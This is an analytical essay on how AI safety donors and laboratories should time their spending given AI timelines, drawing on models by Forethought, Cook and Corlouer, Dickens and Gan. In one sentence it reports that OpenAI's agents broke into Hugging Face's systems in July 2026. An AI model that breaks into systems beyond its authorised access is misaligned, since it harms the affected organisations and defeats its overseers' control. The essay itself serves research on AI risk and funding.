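The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor from January 2026. They consider scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

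In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company is very likely the first to build transformative AI, in a world much like today's. Better software drives very fast progress, which could give one company or government enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. There are no binding international agreements, and safety donors are rich but run out of time to spend most of their money.

By 2035, China may be ahead, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and governments will have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower in these later scenarios, so institutions would get more warning and may have help from human-level AI workers for longer.

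More time also lets resources grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. If it kept growing at those rates, the community would be 1.1 to 1.25 times its December 2026 size by the end of 2027, 2.4 to 7.5 times by the end of 2035, and 6 to 69 times by the end of 2045. But governments and other donors would also have longer to act, which would leave fewer good opportunities.

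The note separates two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

The value of the future matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes power. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how likely humanity is to avoid four other failures if it avoids a takeover. Each probability assumes success in the rows above it.

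| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics: avoided | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Failures of moral reflection or bargaining: avoided | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
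| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows why the risk is lowest at the middle date, 2035. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a dominant lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it has one. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it has one. The combined risk is about 24%. By 2045 the American coup risk has fallen to 7%, but China's chance of dominance has risen to 50%, and the total is about 27%. The total for 2035 is about 20%.

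The note concludes that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines, and 55 to 90% more than on 2045 timelines. The 90% looks too high, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this lowers her estimate for 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

These numbers are guesses, and MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had done the exercise on a different day. They think the method matters more than the result, and that anyone comparing timelines has to consider both how much risk they can remove and how good the future would be.

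They conclude that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated in 2 to 10 years. Within that range, direct work does best on the shorter timelines, because experienced researchers and policymakers can start at once. Funding does best on the longer ones, because new organisations need time to grow and donors may later be able to hire AI researchers in large numbers. Work to improve futures in which AI does not take over probably has the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years.

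### Why a researcher and a funder may disagree

In this example, a researcher and a funder share the same forecast but reach different priorities. Both put the probability of a near threat (before 2030) at 40%, a medium one (in the 2030s) at 40% and a distant one (after that) at 20%. The future is worth 1, 1.4 and 0.8 in these scenarios, roughly in line with Forethought's ratios. The reductions in risk are invented. The researcher can start work tomorrow, while the funder has to pay for new organisations to be built first.

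| | Near | Medium | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Value of the future | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Researcher: risk removed, per million | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Researcher: leverage | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| Researcher: weight | **12** | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Funder: risk removed, per million | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Funder: leverage | 100 | 280 | 160 |
| Funder: weight | 40 | **112** | 32 |

The researcher should give priority to the near threat and the funder to the medium-term one. If the probability of the distant threat stays at 20%, the funder should switch to the near threat once its probability passes 59%, and the researcher should switch to the medium-term threat if the near threat's probability falls below 33%.

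A confident forecast can therefore outweigh the difference in leverage. At a constant hazard rate, Jurkovic's median of early 2028 gives an 81% chance of superintelligence within three years, so both people should plan for the near threat. With Erdil's median of 2040, both should plan for the medium threat. They disagree only when the near and medium scenarios are about equally likely.

Short timelines make a near threat more probable, but they may also reduce what money can do about it. That possibility weakens the argument that donors should spend urgently because timelines are short. Someone making that argument has to name projects that can use the money in time.

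Forethought mainly doubts the value of very large sums, since it is hard to see how tens of billions of dollars could do much good within two years. A few million dollars for an existing team might still do a lot of good for its size. Planning for a medium-term threat is also no reason to hold money back, because an organisation that will matter in 2035 may need its first grant now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably spend more of their money now.

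### Work that pays off within a year

At a constant hazard rate, a project that needs five years to have any effect keeps 77% of its value with Erdil's median but only 6% with Jurkovic's. To beat a one-year project, it would have to do 1.2 times as much good with Erdil's median and 9 times as much with Jurkovic's.

Forethought gives examples of work that needs a long timeline, such as outreach to school pupils, support for politicians in junior offices, and building a safety community in China. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if the timeline is short.

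Jurkovic thinks most people in non-technical AI safety jobs are doing work that is unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and recommends three alternatives. One is to persuade the AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments. Another is to lobby California for a law or executive order that would make them do so. The third is to lobby the federal government, but this depends on an incident in the next six months about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving the AI company Hugging Face.

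The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also want the companies to act first. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they asked the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. They thought such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic recommends that technical researchers outside the companies do work that would make a pause possible, such as measuring how far AI has automated research and how companies use their computing power. Others should look for evidence of danger by investigating incidents and testing whether models have hidden abilities. Company staff can help by giving these researchers access and time. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and control, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

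This plan has little value if timelines are long and the campaign fails, though measurements of AI progress would remain useful. It also depends on Jurkovic's forecast, which has moved by two years since February.

### Paying for more time

Most of these proposals would slow AI development instead of making AI safer directly. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that alignment research lowers this chance by one percentage point a year. By this estimate, a one-year delay would lower the risk by one percentage point.

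Other risks that a safe superintelligence might have prevented build up during the delay. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year. Engineered pandemics add about 0.03 points a year, based on Ord's estimate of 3% a century. Delay therefore reduces the total risk unless alignment research is far less productive than McAleese assumes or the delay itself creates new dangers. For example, chips could keep improving during a pause and allow a more sudden jump in AI's abilities afterwards.

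The values in the worked example can be used to compare a campaign to slow the threat with research. Suppose the threat will be near unless somebody slows it down, and humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding takeover if the threat is near and an 80% chance if it is medium. The expected value of the future is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in the near case and 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 in the medium case. A campaign with a 1% chance of moving the world from the near case to the medium case adds 0.01 × (1.12 − 0.6) = 0.0052. Research would have to lower the risk of takeover in the near case by 0.52 percentage points to add as much.

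That comparison may overstate the campaign's value. Forethought's medium scenario is better partly because the technology develops more slowly, and a political pause might not have the same benefits. If the delay made takeover less likely but left the value of the future at 1, the campaign would be worth as much as a reduction of 0.2 percentage points.

Campaigns may also be able to use money quickly. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that grassroots groups are badly underfunded and that more money would be useful within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and most of the groups supplied their own descriptions for the post, so it is partly an appeal for funds. Even if Gates is right, that doesn't show that these groups could use billions.

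A donor can support both delay and research. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause, which could last decades, but also wants a backup plan. Under that plan, the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their lead over competitors allows, and use the time for alignment research on their most advanced models. The lead might last only two months or six, so the companies need good alignment teams before the pause starts. Alexander objects to giving up this plan for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

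### Work that helps on any timeline

Researchers can also choose methods that would be useful whenever the threat arrives. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind does this. They are highly uncertain about timelines but think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with safety measures that developers can put in place quickly if needed. They concentrate on measures that fit easily into existing training methods. Some other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they might not be ready in time.

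An anytime method can be the best choice overall even if it is not the best for any one timeline. In the worked example, research that helps only if the threat is near removes 30 millionths of the risk in that scenario, for a weight of 12. An anytime method that removes 20 millionths if the threat is near, 10 if it is medium and 5 if it is distant would have a total weight of 8 + 5.6 + 0.8 = 14.4.

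The advantage depends on the method still working later. Techniques that fit the way AI is trained today may be useless if dangerous AI comes from a different technology in the 2040s, or even the 2030s. If the method helped only with a near threat, its weight would fall to 8, and the specialised research would be the better choice.

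## How fast to spend, now or later

Money that a donor holds back can grow and pay for more work later, but it is useless if AI becomes an existential threat before the donor spends it.

The case for waiting is strongest when there is no deadline. A million dollars invested at 5% a year becomes $131 million in a century. The economist Philip Trammell modelled the "patient philanthropist", a donor who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. According to a summary by the Center on Long-Term Risk, this donor earns constant interest, faces diminishing returns on giving, and discounts the future only slightly, to allow for existential catastrophe. Such a donor should invest most of the money and give it away slowly.

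This advice can reverse if the money might become useless before it is spent. If the chance of that is 1% each year, the expected value of waiting a century is still $48 million. If it is 5%, the annual chance implied by Erdil's median, the expected value is $780,000, less than the donor started with.

If the good done each year grows with the logarithm of that year's spending, the best plan is to spend a share of the fund each year equal to the yearly chance that money becomes useless, so 1% a year if that chance is 1%. The fund's rate of return does not affect this share. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also means the donor can afford to spend more now, and under this assumption the two effects cancel out.

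This rule suits causes like malaria prevention, where each year's spending does its good that year. But safety research accumulates, and its benefit depends on how much of it exists when AI becomes dangerous.

### A two-period model

Take a fund of 1 that grows by a fraction *r* if the donor holds it for one period. The donor spends a share *s* now and the rest in the second period. The threat arrives in the first period with probability *p*, in which case only the money already spent has helped. Otherwise it arrives in the second period, after the donor has spent everything. If the good done is the square root of total spending, its expected value is

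EV = p√s + (1 − p)√(s + (1 + r)(1 − s))

Spending slightly more now raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best share the two effects are equal:

p/√s = (1 − p)r/√(1 + r − rs)

Squaring both sides and solving for *s* gives

s = p²(1 + r) / (r²(1 − p)² + rp²)

With growth of 20%, the donor should spend 8% of the fund now if *p* is 5%, and 35% if *p* is 10%. The share reaches 100% when *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*), which is 16.7%. A donor with one dollar left in the fund can spend it now, so that it counts whenever the threat arrives, or hold it until it grows to $1.20, which counts only with probability 1 − *p*. Holding it is worthwhile only if 1.2 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which requires *p* to be below 16.7%.

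If each period is a year, Jurkovic's 43% hazard rate is far above this threshold and Erdil's 5% is well below it. The answer also depends on the fund's growth. A donor who puts *p* at 5% should spend 8% now if the fund grows by 20%, but 40% if it grows by 8.5%. The second period represents all later years combined, so these shares are not annual spending rates.

The model assumes that money spent quickly works as well as money spent slowly. In practice, a charity that doubles its staff in a year will make some bad hires, and a funder who has to empty an account by December will approve weaker projects. Suppose that spending a share *s* of the fund at once buys only *s* − 0.1*s*² of useful work. Spending half at once then wastes 2.5% of the fund, and spending all of it wastes 10%.

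| Chance that the threat arrives in the first period | Best share to spend now | Best share if haste wastes money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 35% | 22% |
| 16.7% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 100% | 89% |
| 33.3% or more | 100% | 100% |

The penalty hardly matters to a donor who was going to spend slowly anyway, but near the old threshold it cuts the best share to spend quickly from the whole fund to less than half. With the penalty, the last dollar spent in haste buys only 80 cents' worth of work, so the donor should spend the whole fund quickly only if the chance of an early threat is at least one in three.

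### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AI, through personal contacts or laws.

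Both are stocks, meaning that they build up with spending and wear away with time. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the inputs, the money *M*, the research *R* and the influence *I* change each year as follows:

change in M = rM − x_R − x_I

change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here *x_R* and *x_I* are the yearly spending on research and on influence. The small exponents make returns within any one year diminish much faster than in the two-period example. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and quadrupling it produces 52% more. This favours spreading money over many years.

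Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, because the companies the funder has ties with may lose their lead. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, which *c* represents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence together determine *preparedness*, *S*. They are partial substitutes, so a funder with plenty of research and no influence is badly prepared. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

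chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The constants *l* and *S₀* represent how hard the problem is. In the easy case, success has a 25% chance if AGI arrives immediately, and ten more units of preparedness raise this to 71%. The same ten units raise it from 10% to 23% in the medium case and from 4% to 6% in the hard case. The funder wants to maximise the probability-weighted average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

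Cook and Corlouer look for the best schedule using optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path instead of a single number. Each stock has a shadow price, which is how much one more unit at a given date would add to the overall chance of success. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar left in the fund are all worth the same. If research were worth more, the funder could do better by moving money into it until diminishing returns closed the gap. They solve the equations numerically, which does not guarantee that their schedule is the best one.

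The table gives the approximate share of the fund to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

Donors at the time were spending 1 to 3% of their capital a year on AI safety, which was too slow in every case. In the medium case, the best schedule does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if the median AI timeline is 2030, and 12% better if it is 2050.

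A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, the first dollars make little difference because preparedness is still on the flat part of the curve. A funder with decades to wait can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part, but a funder with only a few years doesn't have time to do this.

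The high rates also depend on being fairly sure of the roughly 40 inputs. Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each, sometimes no more. A month after publication, Cook replaced most of the fixed guesses with probability distributions and looked for the spending rate that did best on average. The best rate was 4 to 6% a year for a funder who never changes it, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards for a funder who changes it once. These results come from few samples, but they are far below the 25 to 35% for a median timeline of 2030.

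### The fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer's model also lets the funder learn exactly how long is left shortly before AGI arrives. They call this a *fire alarm*. Once it sounds, the funder spends as much of the remaining money as possible.

In the main version of the model, the prospect of an alarm raises the best spending rate instead of favoring a large reserve. Cook and Corlouer did not expect this, but their inputs suggest why. They assume that money buys very little at the last minute, because only a few researchers inside the leading company would have the access they need, and because people care less about pay if they think AGI is imminent. In the equations, a reserve a tenth of the size still buys 89% as much emergency research. Doubling the stock of research built up beforehand makes the emergency work 23% more productive, so doing research early is the better way to prepare for an alarm.

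In the later version with random inputs, Cook assumes that emergency spending works as well as ordinary spending, and expects the best spending rate would be higher without the alarm. Whether a reserve is useful therefore depends on what money could buy in the final few months.

In the model, a six-month alarm during which the funder can spend 10% of the money raises the discounted chance of success by 36%, and a one-year alarm during which the funder can spend 20% raises it by 56%. But the model assumes that the funder knows the date with certainty. METR's findings in late 2026 were not an alarm in this sense, because they left forecasters divided. A donor who waits for an alarm that everybody accepts may never get one.

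### What has changed since 2022

In October 2022 the Metaculus median forecast for AGI was 2040. By May 2026 the aggregate forecast was 2031, and several forecasters now expect an even earlier date. These shorter timelines push the best spending rate up, towards or beyond the first column of the table.

The money available has also changed. Cook and Corlouer assumed that donors had set aside $4 billion for AI safety, based on a total of $32.3 billion for effective altruism. Of that total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. AI companies' shares have since created far larger fortunes. If a tenth of the projected $370 billion in new philanthropic assets went to AI safety, the field would have $37 billion, about nine times what the model assumed. A richer funder should spend a larger share each year, because it can afford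 to aim directly for the steep part of the curve. In the model, having ten times the money roughly doubles the funder's chance of success.

By this measure, donors may still be spending too slowly. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion of AI safety commitments in 2026 is 25% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer started with, but only 2.7% of $37 billion. The comparison is rough because much of the new wealth can't be spent yet and other donors also give.

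If AI research assistants make safety research much cheaper, there is more reason to wait. Cook and Corlouer leave out this effect because they treat progress in AI and progress in safety as independent, so in their analysis research costs the same in 2030 as in 2022.

The effect of faster-growing investments is less clear. In the two-period model, higher growth favors holding money back. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it raises the best spending rate, probably because it makes the funder richer over time, and richer funders move sooner to the steep part of the curve.

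The authors think their biggest weakness is leaving out research the funder doesn't pay for. AI companies now do a lot of it. If other researchers are likely to solve the problem eventually, the funder's work matters most when AGI arrives before they have solved it, which is another reason to spend early.

### Why Dickens's model spends more slowly

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021), Michael Dickens reached much lower spending rates. The donor in his model also controls all the money for AI safety, and decides once a decade how much to spend. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it friendly. The model assumes that everyone dies unless enough research has been done by the time AGI arrives, in which case humanity survives.

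If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 3% of the fund a year (30% per decade) near the median date. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then 1% a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% a year after that.

The low spending rates in Dickens's model come mainly from the donor's goal. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, but Dickens's donor also values the money left over afterwards. The donor's payoff is the logarithm of the remaining capital if humanity survives and zero if it does not, so each dollar spent on research reduces the payoff from survival even when the research works. In an earlier draft that did not value leftover money, Dickens found that the donor should spend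 much more each decade, and under some conditions everything at once.

The unit used to measure the leftover money in effect determines how bad extinction is compared with having less money, because the logarithm of an amount changes with the unit. In millions of dollars, halving a fund of $1 billion lowers its logarithm by 10%, so spending half the fund is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by at least a ninth. In single dollars, the same halving lowers the logarithm by only 3.3%, so a much smaller improvement is enough.

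A donor who thinks extinction would be incomparably worse than a smaller fund should give little weight to Dickens's rates. The rates make more sense for a donor with other uses for the money, such as improving farm animal welfare. Dickens changed the draft, reasoning that donors who can spend money only on AI safety should obviously spend a lot on it. In both versions, the shorter the timeline, the faster donors should spend.

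Neither model neatly handles grants that are themselves investments, such as training a researcher, which uses money now to produce more work later. Cook and Corlouer's second model covers these grants by replacing money with *capacity*, which includes people, skills and trust. A community can let its capacity grow or "crunch", using it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as asking AI developers for favours. In this model, a community should use 5 to 10% of its capacity a year on crunching if the median timeline is 2030, and at most about 3% if the median is later. So a community can spend at a high rate without putting every dollar into work with immediate results.

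### How much the forecast matters

The best spending rate can be anywhere from 5% to 35%, depending on the timeline. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) tested whether a donor therefore has to settle the timeline first, using a funder undecided between two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039.

Large errors in forecasting AI timelines substantially reduce what a funder can expect to achieve. If a funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast becomes nearly certain of the earlier one and changes the spending plan to match, the funder expects to do 40% better than under the old plan. Switching in the other direction gains 20%. When the problem is hard, the most damaging mistake is to be wrongly confident of a near date, presumably because the funder has then spent most of the money by the time a larger sum could have made a difference.

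Cook found that a funder gains almost nothing by changing the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points, and should barely change the spending schedule even after moving from 40% to 60%. If the two forecasts are equally likely, their combined median is 2030, and moving ten points of probability from one to the other shifts that median by about a year. A donor therefore has little reason to rewrite a budget each time a forecaster's median moves by about a year.

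In the two-period model, suppose the true chance of an early threat is 10%, but the donor thinks it is 5%. The donor then spends 8% of the fund now instead of 35%, but the plan's expected value is only 0.8% lower. The difference is small because, near the best plan, what the donor loses in one scenario is almost exactly what the donor gains in the other. If the true chance is 50%, the same plan loses 31% of the expected value. A donor who spends everything now, believing the chance is 50% when it is really 5%, loses only 4.6%. In this model, spending too slowly is much worse than spending too fast.

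A donor who is unsure whether Jurkovic or Erdil is right can therefore give both forecasts some weight instead of choosing between them. Cook adds that donors were spending less than even the later forecast justified, so there was a case for raising the rate of spending whichever forecast turned out to be correct.

### Saving money to buy AI labour

The main current argument for holding money back is that AI may soon do safety research much more cheaply than people can. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable. For the same reason, MacAskill suggests that large donors should give away little before 2030.

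Suppose AI labour soon lets a dollar buy ten times as much research, and the fund also grows by 20%. A dollar saved until then would buy twelve times as much as a dollar spent now, which is a return of 1,100% in the two-period model. A donor who sees a 43% chance that the threat arrives first should spend only 5% of the fund now. That share rises to 19% if the chance is 60%, and to 65% if it is 80%. The donor should spend everything now only if the chance is above 92%. The argument for waiting holds even on very short timelines if AI labour becomes that cheap in time to be useful.

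One problem with waiting is that AI labour becomes cheaper for everyone. AI companies can run their own systems on safety research, and other donors can hire the same systems. If the whole field gets ten times as much done, and returns are logarithmic, each further unit of research is worth a tenth as much. It is then best for a small donor to spend everything now if the chance of an early threat is above 52%, down from 92% without this effect.

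AI may also become good at some kinds of research long before others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes direct alignment work, which makes a particular system safer, for example by preparing training data; empirical research, which runs experiments towards a given aim; and conceptual research, which works out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Running experiments best suits AI's present abilities. Designing tests and benchmarks is often the hardest part of an experimental project, but Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual work and thinks that AI could automate the rest of empirical research without automating this part.

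This suggests spending some of the money now and saving the rest. Experiments that AI could run for a tenth of the price next year can often wait. Conceptual work, tests and training people to direct AI systems that do research are worth paying for now, because cheap AI labour is much less useful without them. A donor who saves everything could later have plenty of money for experiments but no good way to tell which results to trust.

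A fund that waits to buy AI labour also needs somebody willing to sell it. The most capable systems may be available only inside the companies that build them, and those companies could decide to use their chips for something else. Large purchases could also push up the price of computing power when demand is already high. The tenfold saving therefore depends on companies selling the labour and on the price of computing power not rising too much.

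### When laboratories should use computing power for safety

AI companies face a version of the same choice, but they cannot save unused chip time for next year. They can choose when to shift computing power to safety work from serving customers or from research that makes their models more capable.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice over an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats the top human experts. At the start, a laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A regulator wants to minimise the risk of losing control of AI, but limits how much service customers may lose and how late each new capability may arrive.

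Some of the danger in the model accumulates with every month spent at a given level of capability, and some comes from each step up to a higher level. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both by the same proportion:

hazard rate = (risk from time at this level + risk from advancing) × e^(−S)

Knowledge gained in the first month lowers the danger in all the remaining months, while knowledge gained in the last month protects hardly anything. Computing power for customers, on the other hand, becomes more valuable as time passes, because the models it runs are better. A company should therefore concentrate its safety work early. Gan derives how the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should change each month:

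growth of ratio = 2 × growth of safety productivity − 2 × (hazard now ÷ hazard still to come) − growth of total computing − growth of model quality + 2 × discount rate

If a month of safety work is equally productive throughout, the growth of total computing alone makes the ratio fall by at least 10% a month. The company still shouldn't do much less safety work in absolute terms, because total computing power in the model doubles every six months, or grows 12% a month. If customers kept a constant share and the ratio fell by exactly 10% a month, safety computing would stay almost level. The company should start with a large amount of safety computing instead of building it up gradually.

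In the main example, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, equal to about two months of average service. The early safety work this makes possible cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these results depend on that example and are not forecasts. They also depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, which Gan set so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%.

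A laboratory does best to start early unless AI labour makes safety research more productive fast enough to justify waiting. Productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month, and more than triple over the whole takeoff. Even a tenfold rise at a steady pace would only just be enough, and only while less than 1% of the remaining danger falls in the current month. A donor has more reason to wait than a laboratory, because the donor's money can earn interest and holding it takes nothing from customers.

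The case for starting early also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends. If some danger remains afterward, knowledge gained late is worth more and the ratio should fall more slowly, though it still falls in Gan's model.

Taking computing power from capability research instead of from customers would also slow the takeoff, giving safety knowledge more time to build up. Gan finds that research is the better source if customers would get less than 63.5% of the computing power after the takeoff. Above that level, customers lose too much from the delay in reaching the end of the takeoff.

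### Funds that depend on AI share prices

Much of the money that donors could spend on AI safety now or hold for later is in AI companies. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

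Stan warns that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, runs partly on a $36.6 million philanthropic grant. If share prices fall, funding for such work could shrink when it is most needed.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) first asks how likely a crash is, defined as a fall of about 80% in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One commenter reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that exposure to a crash extends beyond AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation to older donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

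Another comment Chen collected suggests the exposure may be harmless, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. If share prices fall because AI has stopped improving, the threat is further away and donors have more time to rebuild their funds. AI shares then work as a kind of insurance that pays out most when the danger is greatest. But a crash could have other causes. Chen's example is a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Price competition could also destroy AI companies' profits while AI keeps improving. In either case, donors would lose their money and the danger would remain.

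Fear of a crash is a reason to sell AI shares, but not in itself a reason to spend the money sooner. Suppose a safe investment would grow by 10% over two years, and AI shares have a 10% chance of losing 80% of their value in that time. If the good a donor does grows with the square root of the money spent, the shares are the better choice only if they would rise by more than 24% without a crash. A donor who expects less than that should sell, but can keep the proceeds in safer investments until there is something good to fund.

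For a small donor, the money that others are about to give matters more than the growth of the donor's own fund. Suppose total spending on AI safety will grow tenfold in the second period, whatever this donor does. With logarithmic returns, a dollar spent now is worth ten times as much if the threat arrives early as if it arrives late. The donor should then spend everything now if the chance of an early threat is above 2%, compared with 16.7% for someone who controls all the money. A possible crash in funding raises the donor's threshold only slightly, to 2.7% if there is a 10% chance that total spending only doubles.

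## Whether money can buy the right people in time

A donor who decides to spend quickly on AI safety has to find people to hire. Colbourn wanted to look for the most capable people in the world, whatever they currently work on, and pay them enough to switch to AI safety.

### Colbourn's fellowship

Colbourn proposed an invitation-only fellowship. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted to work on alignment, and the fellowship would invite those unlikely to do so otherwise. Obvious candidates were mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal, Nobel laureates, champion programmers and the most sought-after engineers. The first offer might be $5 million for a year. If a candidate declined, the fellowship could raise the sum, in principle to as much as $1 billion, or ask for as little as three months.

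Fellows would be paid regardless of their results, unlike prize winners. They would start with a two-week retreat and could bring their families. They would read for the first week and talk with alignment researchers in the second. Those who became seriously interested would get a longer sabbatical, working mostly from home. Their employers might get money too. For example, Colbourn suggested $5 million for the University of California, Los Angeles, if its mathematician Terence Tao accepted $10 million.

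Colbourn thinks one exceptional person could matter more in alignment than in most other fields. Someone who discovered a new source of clean energy would still need many people to build it, but someone who proved that an AI design is safe would only have to convince the few people building the first such system.

Before publishing the proposal in 2023, Colbourn privately approached people and organisations with enough prestige to run it, but none took it on. By the time of publication a moratorium seemed more urgent, but Colbourn still hoped somebody would try the fellowship.

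### Whether money moves such people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the institute would certainly pay the mathematician Terence Tao if he wanted to work on alignment, but that whenever he asked about recruiting people like Tao, advisers told him money could not get them to work on problems that didn't interest them. He added that the institute had found this to be largely true of university professors. In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called P. quoted this remark on the forum LessWrong, noted that nobody seemed to have asked Tao, and drafted an email to him.

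One reader thought the advisers were partly wrong. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists. Colbourn cites both examples but notes that the Huawei recruits all kept working on subjects close to their earlier research. Kumar did change fields, though the reader could not say whether money was the reason.

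The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a better example. Early in 2022 he wrote that it would take a fascinating technical problem to get him to work on alignment. Readers of his blog then asked him what it would take, Jan Leike of OpenAI made him an offer, and he agreed to spend a year on alignment there. According to one of P.'s readers, Aaronson had provisionally named a price of $500,000 for the year, a tenth of Colbourn's opening figure. He had known about the alignment problem for a long time, so a serious offer may have been all he needed.

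In 2025 Meta made far larger offers to people who already worked in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted when Meta roughly doubled the offer. So very large sums do persuade some people to change jobs, but Colbourn's fellows would also have to change fields, which Deitke did not have to do.

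The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at a press conference afterwards that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026). He called AI safety the most important question of our time. He had co-written a paper in 2025 on ways that AI could kill most or all of humanity, so he was already worried about the problem before he announced the move.

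Both men fit the advisers' rule, since the work already interested them. An invitation and a normal salary may be enough for people like them, in which case most of the $5 million would be wasted. The money would matter most for someone with no interest in alignment, and there is no public record of anyone making such a person an offer on Colbourn's scale.

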